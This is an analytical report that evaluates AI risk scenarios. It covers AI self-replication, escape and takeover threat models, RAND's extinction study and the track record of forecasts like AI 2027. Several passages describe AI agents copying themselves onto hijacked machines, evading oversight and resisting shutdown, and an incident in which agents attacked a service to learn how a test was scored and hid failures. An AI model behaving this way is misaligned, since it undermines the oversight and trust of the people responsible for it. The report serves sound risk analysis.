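Steps 2 to 4 of the six-step self-replication scenario, from gaining access to a machine to having copies make more copies, all depend on how capable the agent is. Someone who gives each step a separate 50 per cent chance because "agents may not be good enough" counts the same doubt three times. It would be better to estimate how capable agents will be, and then the probability of steps 2 to 4 together at each level of capability. Step 5 also depends on defenders, who benefit from better AI too, so a high estimate for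 the earlier steps doesn't by itself justify a high one for step 5. Step 6 is vague until the author says how much harm counts as serious.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's details gives the chance of that exact story, which few people need. A hospital needs the chance that its computers fail, whichever agent causes the failure, so the estimator must add the chances of the other routes and leave out details that don't affect the damage. If splitting one step into three then changes the answer a lot, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Another test is to estimate the chance that the harm does not happen, by listing what defenders would have to get right. If the two results don't add up to about 100 per cent, neither is ready to use.

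## What it takes for a scenario to be plausible

People often defend an unlikely scenario by calling it plausible, but in everyday use that may only mean the story is well told. Vivid detail makes a story more convincing whether or not it is sound, so a useful definition of "plausible" has to depend on evidence.

### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible, in the sense that matters here, if it fits with what people know. Philosophers of climate science have debated how strict this standard should be, because they often have to judge futures for which they have no reliable probabilities. *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2025) compares several definitions. On the most common one, an event is possible unless somebody recognises that existing knowledge excludes it. This definition is too permissive, because a six-year-old who knows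 almost nothing about hacking can't rule out that the child next door has hacked an offline game on a computer that was switched off. To separate real possibilities from this kind of ignorance, Katzav also requires that something like the present circumstances and known mechanisms could bring the event about.

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) sorts possibilities by what people have shown about them. To verify a possibility is to show that it is consistent with existing knowledge, which is much less than showing that it will happen. Palisade verified that an agent can copy itself from machine to machine when its agent did so along a chain of four servers. To falsify a possibility is to show that it conflicts with existing knowledge. For example, the growth in Palisade's simulator could not continue for a second day because the copies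 would run out of GPUs. Many claims about self-replication have been neither verified nor falsified. Nobody has shown, for instance, whether thousands of copies could hold on to hijacked data-centre GPUs for months.

Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, describes a dilemma for planners facing these unverified possibilities. If they accept only verified possibilities, they will miss surprises, but if they accept everything that nobody has refuted, they will have too many futures to consider. Betz proposes stating whether each possibility has been verified or merely not refuted, instead of calling them all "possible".

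Plausibility is a stricter standard than possibility. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), which tests its method on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if it has enough evidence behind it to count as "occurrable". This report has so far used a similar working definition, in which a plausible scenario fits what people know and there is some reason to expect each step. An event is probable if it is more likely than not.

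Adding steps to a scenario can make it less probable without making it less plausible. The climatologist Judith Curry (2019) describes a rule from the economist George Shackle, who measured possibility by how surprised people would be if an event happened. Under this rule, two events together are as surprising as the more surprising of them, with the second judged as if the first had happened. A story is therefore as plausible as its least plausible step, however many steps it has. A long scenario made up of likely details contains nothing surprising, even if it has almost no chance of coming true as written. Extra routes to an outcome can raise its probability, but they can't make it more plausible than the most plausible single route does.

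A scenario can be plausible but very unlikely, and most detailed scenarios are. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) found that scenario planners had long treated plausibility and probability as competing ideas, with schools of planning forming around one or the other. Ramírez and Selin argue for combining the two. One reason to combine them is that people who speak only of possibilities have no way to correct for known biases, as Dethier (2023) argues in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*.

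### Four tests for each step

A reader can check a scenario's plausibility by putting four questions to each step:

1. Mechanism: can the author explain how the step happens, using methods and circumstances that exist or that somebody has good reason to expect?
2. Evidence: has something similar happened, or has an experiment produced it?
3. Limits: does the step fit the available hardware, money and time, and the laws of physics?
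4. Opposition: what do defenders do in the meantime, and why isn't it enough?

The first three resemble the checks Curry recommends for extreme climate scenarios, in which a critic examines each link in the story and then compares the outcome and its speed with physical constraints. The fourth is necessary because, unlike an ice sheet, people such as a hospital's IT staff react to others' plans.

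The second test takes the most judgement, because experiments often make things easier than they are in reality. Katzav gives a close parallel. Around 2010, leading climate models could simulate the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents, but only if researchers added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that caused past collapses. Nobody knew how far this flaw distorted the models' predictions, so the simulations were a poor basis for estimating the probability of a collapse. Ignoring the possibility would still have been irresponsible. We should treat Palisade's results the same way, because they come from servers built to be hacked.

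The table applies the four tests to the six-step scenario.

| Step | Mechanism | Evidence | Known limits | What defenders do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model runs unsupervised | Somebody releases it or forgets about it | Anyone can already run an open-weight model | It needs a machine with enough memory | Companies can stop their own models but can't recall downloaded weights |
| 2. It gains access to another machine | Unfixed flaws, stolen logins or rented servers | Laboratory worms and the real break-ins of 2026 | None that rules it out | They fix flaws, but not on every machine |
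| 3. It installs a working copy | It transfers or downloads the weights | Successes on servers that researchers had prepared | Few machines have large GPUs, and transfers are slow | They might notice the traffic, which no experiment has tested |
| 4. The copies do the same | Steps 2 and 3 again | Several generations in laboratories | Nobody has measured how many suitable machines are within reach | They could break the chain, but the experiments left them out |
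| 5. Copies appear faster than people remove them | Each copy sets up more than one other on average | Ordinary malware only | The supply of GPUs | Their speed largely decides the outcome |
| 6. The copies do serious harm | They disrupt machines that essential services need | WannaCry for disruption, nothing for a catastrophe | The copies need power and repairs that people supply | They restore systems, usually with better models than the copies have |

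Steps 1 to 4 are plausible for a small open-weight model that attacks neglected machines. Step 5 is plausible for a few hundred copies, since theft or fraud could probably pay for them, but a large, fast-growing population is an unverified possibility. In step 6, a week of cancelled operations is plausible, but a permanent loss of human control is not, at least with current systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause one. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

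A scenario can also be implausible as a whole even when each step is plausible on its own, because the evidence for the steps may come from different agents. For example, the evidence for real break-ins comes from Claude, while the evidence for full copies comes from Qwen. The writer has to show that a single agent could manage all the steps, or that several agents would have a reason to work together.

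Curry suggests counting the assumptions in a worst-case scenario that experts seriously dispute, and calls the scenario plausible only if it has at most one. The most severe version of the self-replication scenario has at least three: the copies are as capable as the best closed models, they can hold thousands of data-centre GPUs for months, and they share a goal that leads to mass deaths. Curry warns that a simple count can mislead when an assumption barely affects the outcome, but all three of these affect it greatly.

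### Too vague or too specific

Anyone warning about a danger has to decide how much detail to give. Readers dismiss a vague scenario as empty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summarises one common fear, that a system will deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist being shut down. Nobody can test that summary, because it leaves out how any of this would happen. Critics can test a specific scenario, but they may find one weak detail and reject the whole danger, even though it could come about in other ways.

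Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* describes people rejecting arguments about advanced AI both for being too abstract and for being too specific. It quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who complained in 2019 that most arguments for an AI catastrophe relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" and simple thought experiments. In Yudkowsky's best-known concrete example, an AI orders proteins by email, persuades somebody to mix them and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone. Many readers find the machines preposterous and consider the argument no further.

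Nintil recommends arguing from the weakest assumptions that still support the conclusion. Its own scenarios exclude advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman powers of persuasion. The AI in them has a harmful goal from the start, but its advantages are speed, memory and better planning. Weaker assumptions leave critics with fewer assumptions to dispute and make their remaining objections more informative.

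It helps to separate the details that a scenario's ending depends on from those that are only illustrations. If someone proved that trading firms never forget agents, the hospital story could use a university instead. But replacing the trading firm would not fix the story if copies couldn't obtain enough GPUs. A critic who refutes a detail should therefore check whether an obvious replacement works. The author should name a specific replacement, because "it would find another way" can be said in defense of any story.

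### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some writers think "it would find another way" is a good enough answer. Yudkowsky coined the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being confident that a very intelligent system will reach its goal while having little idea how. Nintil illustrates it with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. An ordinary player can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The reasoning also works outside games. Security specialists are almost certain that researchers will find flaws in web browsers next year, though nobody can describe those flaws yet.

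Both predictions rely on a track record. AlphaGo has beaten strong opponents under the same rules, and researchers find flaws in browsers every year. No such record exists for a contest between AI systems and humanity, so using the argument there assumes that the AI systems would be superior, which is the point in dispute. Go also starts from an almost even position, and even a brilliant player can lose from a bad enough one. Nintil notes that a powerful AI would be harmless in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and severely constrained in seventeenth-century London. Copies running on hijacked television boxes would start with a tiny share of the world's computing power.

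Nintil also doubts that an AI's methods would be as unforeseeable as the argument implies. A person in the tenth century could not have imagined air conditioning because nobody then knew the physics. People now know most of the physics that matters on Earth, and can predict that a hostile AI would begin by acquiring resources and protecting itself. This is a fair point about the broad steps, but it is less reassuring about computer security, where attackers regularly find surprising methods that need no new physics.

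The argument is therefore sound only for some steps of a scenario. Given the Toronto experiment, an author can reasonably predict that a similar agent will get into some neglected machines, without saying which flaws it will use. No comparable experiment has shown copies spreading faster than a determined clean-up removes them, so an author whose scenario depends on this has to explain how it would happen.

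### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation published a study that tried to describe in detail how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

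The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors after the collapse of the society that maintained the AI's machines. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes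 the report's conclusion that the researchers could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

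In Betz's terms, the study falsified the nuclear route and left the pathogen route unverified. For the climate route, it verified the physical danger but not the AI's part in it. None of the three could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to conceal its actions and get people to help it, and a way to keep running without people. The researchers considered the routes mainly one at a time, but they acknowledge that an attacker could combine them, in which case each would have to achieve less.

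*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, makes two main objections. The first is that RAND gave no reason why a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. The second is that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people than extinction would involve, and then cause extinction at its own pace. The reply points out that the Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people.

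The second objection is right that RAND's findings provide little evidence about loss of control, which the study did not set out to examine. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. The comparison therefore skips the step that most needs explaining, which is how an AI would gain overwhelming force in the first place. People usually respond to a vague scenario by asking for a concrete example, as one commenter on the reply did, and to a specific one by asking "why only three methods?"

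People could also lose control without any attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a gradual loss in which AI systems come to shape all the options that people choose between, perhaps with no dramatic moment. This could happen without self-replication, so evidence against the six steps does not count against it.

### Hidden assumptions and survival stories

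In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academic writing makes catastrophic AI scenarios seem plausible. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications. After removing duplicates and less relevant work, they analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support. Much of the literature defines AI by comparing it with people, as if the two were rivals in a game, and a considerable share ties the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. One paper stipulates that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few papers discuss infrastructure, institutions, politics or the power of large technology companies.

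The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to the six-step scenario, since an agent can follow an instruction to spread without being conscious. The criticism about infrastructure does apply, because somebody owns each server, pays for its electricity and may investigate when it slows down. A scenario that leaves these people out fails the fourth test. Researchers have already tested steps 2 to 4 of this scenario, so Bareis and colleagues go too far when they describe such futures as impossible to prove or disprove, though the description does fit a distant superintelligence. Most of those tests came after the 2024 search, and many appeared as company or nonprofit reports, which a review of peer-reviewed papers would have left out.

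A different response is to demand more detail from the sceptics. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must think one of these premises fails, and should be able to explain how. The paper identifies four main ways a premise could fail and a difficulty for each.

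| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Abilities keep improving, with vast amounts of money and talent behind them |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every competitor has a reason to continue, so the whole world would have to agree |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | They may compete with people for resources and resist human control |
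| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards must be, for thousands of years |

This is a good challenge to someone who puts the risk near zero without giving a reason, but it is less effective against someone who thinks the risk is small. Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. If each had a 68 per cent chance of coming true after the previous ones had failed, the risk would be about 1 per cent. A 68 per cent chance is optimistic for a worldwide ban, but not absurd. Cappelen and colleagues also leave open how AI would destroy humanity, so they ask sceptics for a kind of detail they don't provide themselves.

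In fairness, the same tests should apply to both sides' stories. A sceptic about self-replication might argue that copies would die out because internet providers would isolate infected homes. That story has a mechanism, and the clean-up of the Mirai botnet provides some evidence for it. The fourth test then applies in reverse, so the sceptic has to consider what the copies would do in the meantime. They might, for example, move to countries where providers do nothing. Curry likewise places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a scenario is possible or that it is impossible.

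### What outsiders can check when authors withhold details

The details that would let readers check a dangerous scenario are often the ones that would help somebody carry it out. An author may therefore leave out which flaw an agent used or how a pathogen was made. Vermeer's article doesn't name the gases that could overheat the planet. Withholding such facts is reasonable, but readers then can't tell whether an author is being careful or has no details to withhold.

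Quantities are usually safe to publish, and outsiders can use them to check a scenario. Vermeer compares the amount of gas required with the world's yearly output of plastic, which is more than 400 million tonnes. A reader can confirm from this that industry could handle the amount, but the article doesn't give enough information to confirm that this much gas would make the Earth uninhabitable, which depends on the gas. For self-replication, a reader who knows the number of weights can work out how much memory a copy needs, how long a transfer takes and roughly what the hardware costs. These calculations can rule out some scenarios without any information about how to break into a system.

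Experimenters can also report how many attempts succeeded, what they gave the agent and whether anyone was defending the targets, without publishing the attacks. The best substitute for publishing whatever remains secret is a review by independent specialists who see the full account and are free to publish their disagreement. Outsiders can check who the reviewers were, what access they had and whether the author chose them. If nobody outside the author's organisation has seen the withheld step, readers should treat it as an unverified possibility, however confident the author sounds.

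## How earlier AI scenarios compare with what happened

Two detailed accounts of AI progress are old enough to check against events. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, and was the lead author of the second, AI 2027, published in April 2025. A third scenario, by a different author, describes uncontrolled AI systems multiplying from mid-2026.

### How to score a scenario

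Counting a scenario's true sentences is a poor way to score it, because they make different kinds of claim. Suppose that criminals release a self-copying agent in 2029 and its copies overload a hospital group's systems. The invented story about a trading firm's forgotten agent in 2027 would then deserve four separate marks:

- Direction: right, because self-copying agents did disrupt a hospital.
- Mechanism: partly right. Copies overloaded the systems, but somebody released them on purpose.
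- Date: two years too early.
- Incidental detail: wrong about the trading firm, which hardly matters.

The mechanism matters most to someone choosing defences, and the date to someone deciding whether to pay for them this year.

A scorer should also check what the scenario left out, because it could be right in every sentence and still omit the most important event of the year. The scorer should then compare the scenario with a baseline that extends existing trends. In 2021 anyone could have predicted larger models this way, so a writer should get little credit for that prediction and more for predicting a change that the trend did not imply.

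Selection bias is harder to correct for, because people quote the scenarios that came true and forget the others. *State of AI Report* (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids this by grading every forecast it publishes. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Graders can also bend their standards after the event. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay, guards against this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The essay's clearest miss was predicting that open-source models would fade, when the models that have since copied themselves in full are open-weight.

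### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly. He went through the results in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

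| What the 2021 story described | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: intense hype, and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Hype grew and training costs passed $100 million | Right |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | The fight began in 2022 | Right direction, late date |
| 2024: new factories ease the chip shortage | Most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
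| 2024 to 2026: AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political territories | People used AI for propaganda, but no such split occurred | Wrong mechanism and scale |
| 2025: developers make models run for longer, in organised groups, instead of making them bigger | Agents and long written reasoning became central | Right, including the date |
| 2025: training on the board game Diplomacy leads to capable agents | Agents arrived, but through training on coding, mathematics and web research | Right date, wrong mechanism |
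| 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work | They did | Right |

There is also a wrong incidental detail, a passing reference to "Harris' election" in 2024.

Kokotajlo's prediction about running models for longer deserves the most credit, because he could not have reached it by extending the trends of 2021. Those trends were towards bigger and more expensive models, and he took his figures for computing costs from somebody else's extrapolation. He predicted the shift towards models that write notes to themselves and check one another's work after asking what an engineer would try next with a program that predicts text. He also told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

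His worst errors were about institutions. He assumed that technology companies would keep moderating political speech as they did in 2021, and that their opponents would build a separate internet in response. Several companies later changed their moderation policies. Step 5 of a self-replication scenario could be wrong in the same way, because it depends on what internet providers, cloud companies and police decide to do.

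Some of the predictions are too vague to judge. Kokotajlo thinks the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he described or negligible, because nobody outside the platforms can measure it. In response to the charge that he overestimated physical progress, he points out that his story had no self-driving cars. But driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2024, so the story underestimated progress in that area.

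In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario of their own from 2021. This is a fair way to compare his judgement with theirs. But a scenario can be the best of a small group even if such scenarios are rarely right, and somebody deciding whether to rely on one needs to know how often they are.

### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027* gave "predictive accuracy" as its goal. In the scenario, unreliable AI assistants appear in mid-2025, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work. Late that year, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research and good at hacking. Agents automate much of the company's coding in early 2026, and China concentrates its AI research in one national effort in the middle of the year. During 2027, AI goes from doing all the coding to being superintelligent,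 with abilities far beyond those of humans.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. They had put OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of at most two months among the top American companies. They judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but conceded that one, about written rules for a model's behaviour, was already true when they published it.

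The 65 per cent figure is an average across categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated it this way because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. In July, they added a note that newer data also pointed to about 75 per cent. By August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rise since February is partly due to a change in which predictions were counted, as the group had removed some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group called the early-2026 chapter "very on-point" and the one about China more of a miss. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI.

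*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count from April 2026, marks 27 of 53 predictions (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 14 (26 per cent) had been confirmed. Leaving out the 22 predictions that were still emerging or untestable would raise the 51 per cent to 87 per cent, so the result depends on the choice of denominator.

*AI 2027* may have predicted events too early partly because of how it was written. Its full text explains that the authors repeatedly asked "what would happen next". Suppose a story has five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of taking three months, a 30 per cent chance of taking six and a 20 per cent chance of taking twelve. A writer who chooses the most likely duration for each step gets a total of 15 months. The average total is 28.5 months, and the chance of finishing in 15 is only about 3 per cent. Stories written this way tend to predict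 events too early because a step can take much longer than its most likely duration but cannot take less than zero time.

AI 2027 was moderately too fast in a period when most forecasts were too slow. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On some questions, AI 2027 did no better than the crowd. Respondents to the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated SWE-bench scores, expecting 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81.

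### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches human experts across the board, but they never treated it as certain. Their median dates were somewhat later, and they have since moved their dates both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ slightly, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size.

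| When | Estimate |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI takes over all coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or the early 2030s (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for this moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall; Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

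A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason for the November change. METR estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

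The story's 2027 therefore looks more realistic than it did a year ago, but the model meant to support its dates has done badly, because it gave this outcome a chance of only one in 25. The new estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

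### Criticism of the models behind AI 2027

The original dates rested partly on a curve for the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code behind the curve. titotal, a computational physicist, found most of the objections still valid after the forecasters updated their model in June 2025. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response, says the critique's main target is the assumption of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

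The assumption is powerful. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, the total for any number of doublings is at most

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The curve reaches infinity after 40 months whether AI can now do one-minute or one-day tasks, so the prediction depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the starting point would matter a great deal and the curve would never reach infinity. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its August update that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it can lead to vastly different predictions. The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

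Kokotajlo was impressed that three methods, based on task length, programming speed and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement therefore adds less confidence in the date than agreement among three independent studies would.

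Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the curve using data from inside AI companies. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. By that standard, AI 2027 overestimated the length of task AI could now manage by a factor of more than 100. AI 2027 used a scale based on tidy software tasks and warned that real work might be different, so Naam's data don't prove that it misjudged the benchmark. They do weaken the link from the benchmark to automated research, on which the 2027 chapters depend. Naam also reports that the real-world figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. METR's report and Naam's data are conflicting evidence about how much AI helps with AI research.

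### A wave of rogue AIs from mid-2026

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on AI 2027 that departs from it in mid-2026. In early 2026, somebody develops the first AI able to copy itself across the cloud without human control. About six months later, a model capable enough to do this becomes freely available and people begin to release it, some carelessly and others after giving it money and instructions to replicate. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 copies, of which 70 per cent work to earn money, 20 per cent wage cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have other goals and 3 per cent try to do harm. There are a million copies by April 2027.

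The capability arrived roughly when it does in the story. Palisade's experiments in May 2026 showed open-weight models copying themselves from server to server, though only onto easy targets. The motive in the story, an order from a person, is also the best-supported one. But the story's wave of copies has not happened. In October, Anthropic's researchers wrote that no full rogue replicator existed yet. A wave like the one in the story would also have been noticed, since it causes a brief public panic and leads governments to assemble teams to hunt the copies.

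Running as many copies as the story describes would also be expensive. Renting servers for 100,000 copies of Palisade's 27-billion-weight model would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion a year, roughly a third to three-fifths of what American victims reported losing to business email fraud in 2023. In the story, the people who release the copies provide start-up funds, but most copies would have to earn the rest within months.

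The record so far counts against one assumption in the scenario, that a mass release follows soon after the capability exists. The author could answer that the wave is merely late, and a model better at breaking into defended systems might still start one.

### How assumptions decide the ending

Several other writers have imagined AI systems escaping onto the internet. The runaway system is U3 in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, ALICE in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* and Clippy in *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*. In *AI and Leviathan*, several weaker agents leak out.

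| Story | Capability | Resources | Human response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue Replication Timeline, up to late 2026 | Hacks about as well as a human professional and can barely improve itself | Start-up money and its own earnings | Governments hunt the most harmful copies | Widespread disruption |
| U3 | Designs new pathogens | A copy inside its developer, which keeps improving, and human helpers | Nobody notices the escape | The survivors of a plague surrender |
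| ALICE | Runs scams and attacks infrastructure | Too little computing power, so it demands more | The developer announces the escape at once | Riots, and demands to the US president |
| Clippy | Rapidly improves itself | A billion hacked devices | An attempt to lock down the internet fails | Human extinction within a month |
| The leaked agents | Act as intelligent malware | Infected computers | Countries take control of computing and networks | Political upheaval, in which rogue AI plays a small part |

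The worst endings come from stories in which the AI keeps improving after its escape and people respond late or badly. In stories where it cannot improve much and governments notice, the result is expensive disorder. Evidence about self-improvement and detection is therefore more useful for judging whether an escape would be catastrophic than a count of the stories that end badly, which would only reflect what their writers assumed.

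The AI Futures Project tried a more controlled comparison in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*. It changed two main assumptions of AI 2027, including how Agent-4, a powerful AI with goals its developers never intended, behaves when people threaten it. It also changed several smaller ones, such as the competence of the US government, so the comparison can't show how much each change matters. The timeline stayed the same, but these modest changes made the rest of the story very different and left little of the original ending.

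### What the scenarios missed in July 2026

In the July 2026 incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scored. AI 2027 included two elements of this incident. It predicted that the training that made agents good at coding would also make them good hackers, and it described a model hiding evidence of failure to get better ratings. But it confined that deception to a few staged demonstrations, and predicted that by late 2025 deployed systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024.

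The agents' motive also fits badly into the Rogue Replication Timeline's categories of money, war, destruction and miscellaneous personal missions. The timeline's author did foresee that rogue AIs might cooperate, since they gather in online communities in the scenario, but those AIs had already left human control. In the real case, agents that a company had launched to work separately found one another inside the company's systems.

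AI 2027 also has OpenBrain improving its security by mid-2026 to a level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. When the AI Futures Project checked this prediction in August, it was unsure where AI agents fit in this scheme of security levels, and concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against them. One of the year's most serious breaches came from agents that an AI company was testing, a threat the scenario's security plan left out. A score based only on the scenario's predictions would not count this omission.

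### What the record can support

Kokotajlo is the lead author of both main scenarios, and people take the second seriously partly because of the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, describes the 2021 essay as reading like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", and reports that OpenAI hired him a year after it appeared. If 100 people had written such essays in 2021, each with a 3 per cent chance of doing this well by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 95 per cent. With ten writers, it would be 26 per cent. Few people were writing anything so detailed at the time, so luck and selection probably don't explain the whole result. It is reasonable to conclude that Kokotajlo is unusually good at anticipating the next few years of AI development, but two scenarios can't establish that detailed scenarios are a reliable method.

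The AI Futures Project adjusts its dates by comparing events so far with its scenario, estimating how fast they are moving relative to it, and stretching or compressing the remaining timeline to match. This assumes that the rest of the scenario describes the right events and that one speed applies to all of them. Revenue, public concern and Chinese policy have already moved at very different speeds, and some events in a scenario may never happen.

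Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 is harder to get right than his earlier essay because it has to predict more technological changes. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly extend trends that were visible when he wrote them. Those on late 2027 depend on whether AI can improve itself very quickly, what goals it acquires and whether people can still correct it. Success at predicting revenue or coding scores is little evidence about any of these. AI 2027 has two endings, only one of them disastrous for humanity. Both share every chapter that can be checked against events so far, so even if every prediction up to December 2026 came true, that would support both endings equally.

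## How scenario planning works and how AI risk researchers use it

Scenario planning means testing a plan against several different futures instead of planning only for the most likely one. A planner who writes four contrasting scenarios knows that at least three of them will be wrong. The scenarios are still useful if they show where a plan would fail, or which measures would help whichever future occurs. *AI 2027*, by contrast, aimed at predictive accuracy, so it makes sense to ask how much of it has come true.

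### From nuclear strategy to oil

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) trace scenario planning to the strategist Herman Kahn, who pioneered it at RAND by the 1960s. Pierre Wack introduced it at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Large companies then tended to plan around a single official forecast, and Wack wanted managers to take other futures seriously. Shell came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, which made the method popular in business.

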